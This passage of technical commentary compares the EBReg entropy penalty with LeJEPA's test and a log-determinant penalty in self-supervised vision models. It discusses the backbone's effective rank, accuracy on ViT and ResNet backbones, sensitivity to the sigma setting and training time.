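Within each backbone, Kappiyath and colleagues kept the images, training schedule and evaluation the same, so these are direct comparisons of the penalties. I-JEPA predicts the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and StoP is an addition to it. EBReg acts after the projection head, yet the backbone's rank was higher in every case. With ViT-H, the rank rose by more than 80%, but accuracy improved by only 0.08 points.

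This limits the value of a higher rank. It also complicates the finding that penalties applied after the head leave the backbone with a low effective rank. In LeJEPA's test, ViT-L had an effective rank of 648 out of 1,024 units, or 63%, far above the 7% that Demirel and colleagues measured. Their network was smaller and learned from a tenth as many images, and either difference could explain the gap. The backbone's rank may therefore depend on the setup as much as on the penalty.

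EBReg is also more sensitive to its settings than a log-determinant, which needs no second network. Lowering $\sigma$ from 4.5 to 4.25 reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 67.92% to 62.32%, and doubling the number of updates of the second network reduced it to 58.32%. Each epoch of ViT-L took 500 seconds with EBReg and 440 with LeJEPA's test. Kappiyath and colleagues did not compare EBReg with a log-determinant penalty, so these experiments do not show whether estimating the full entropy improves on the Gaussian formula.
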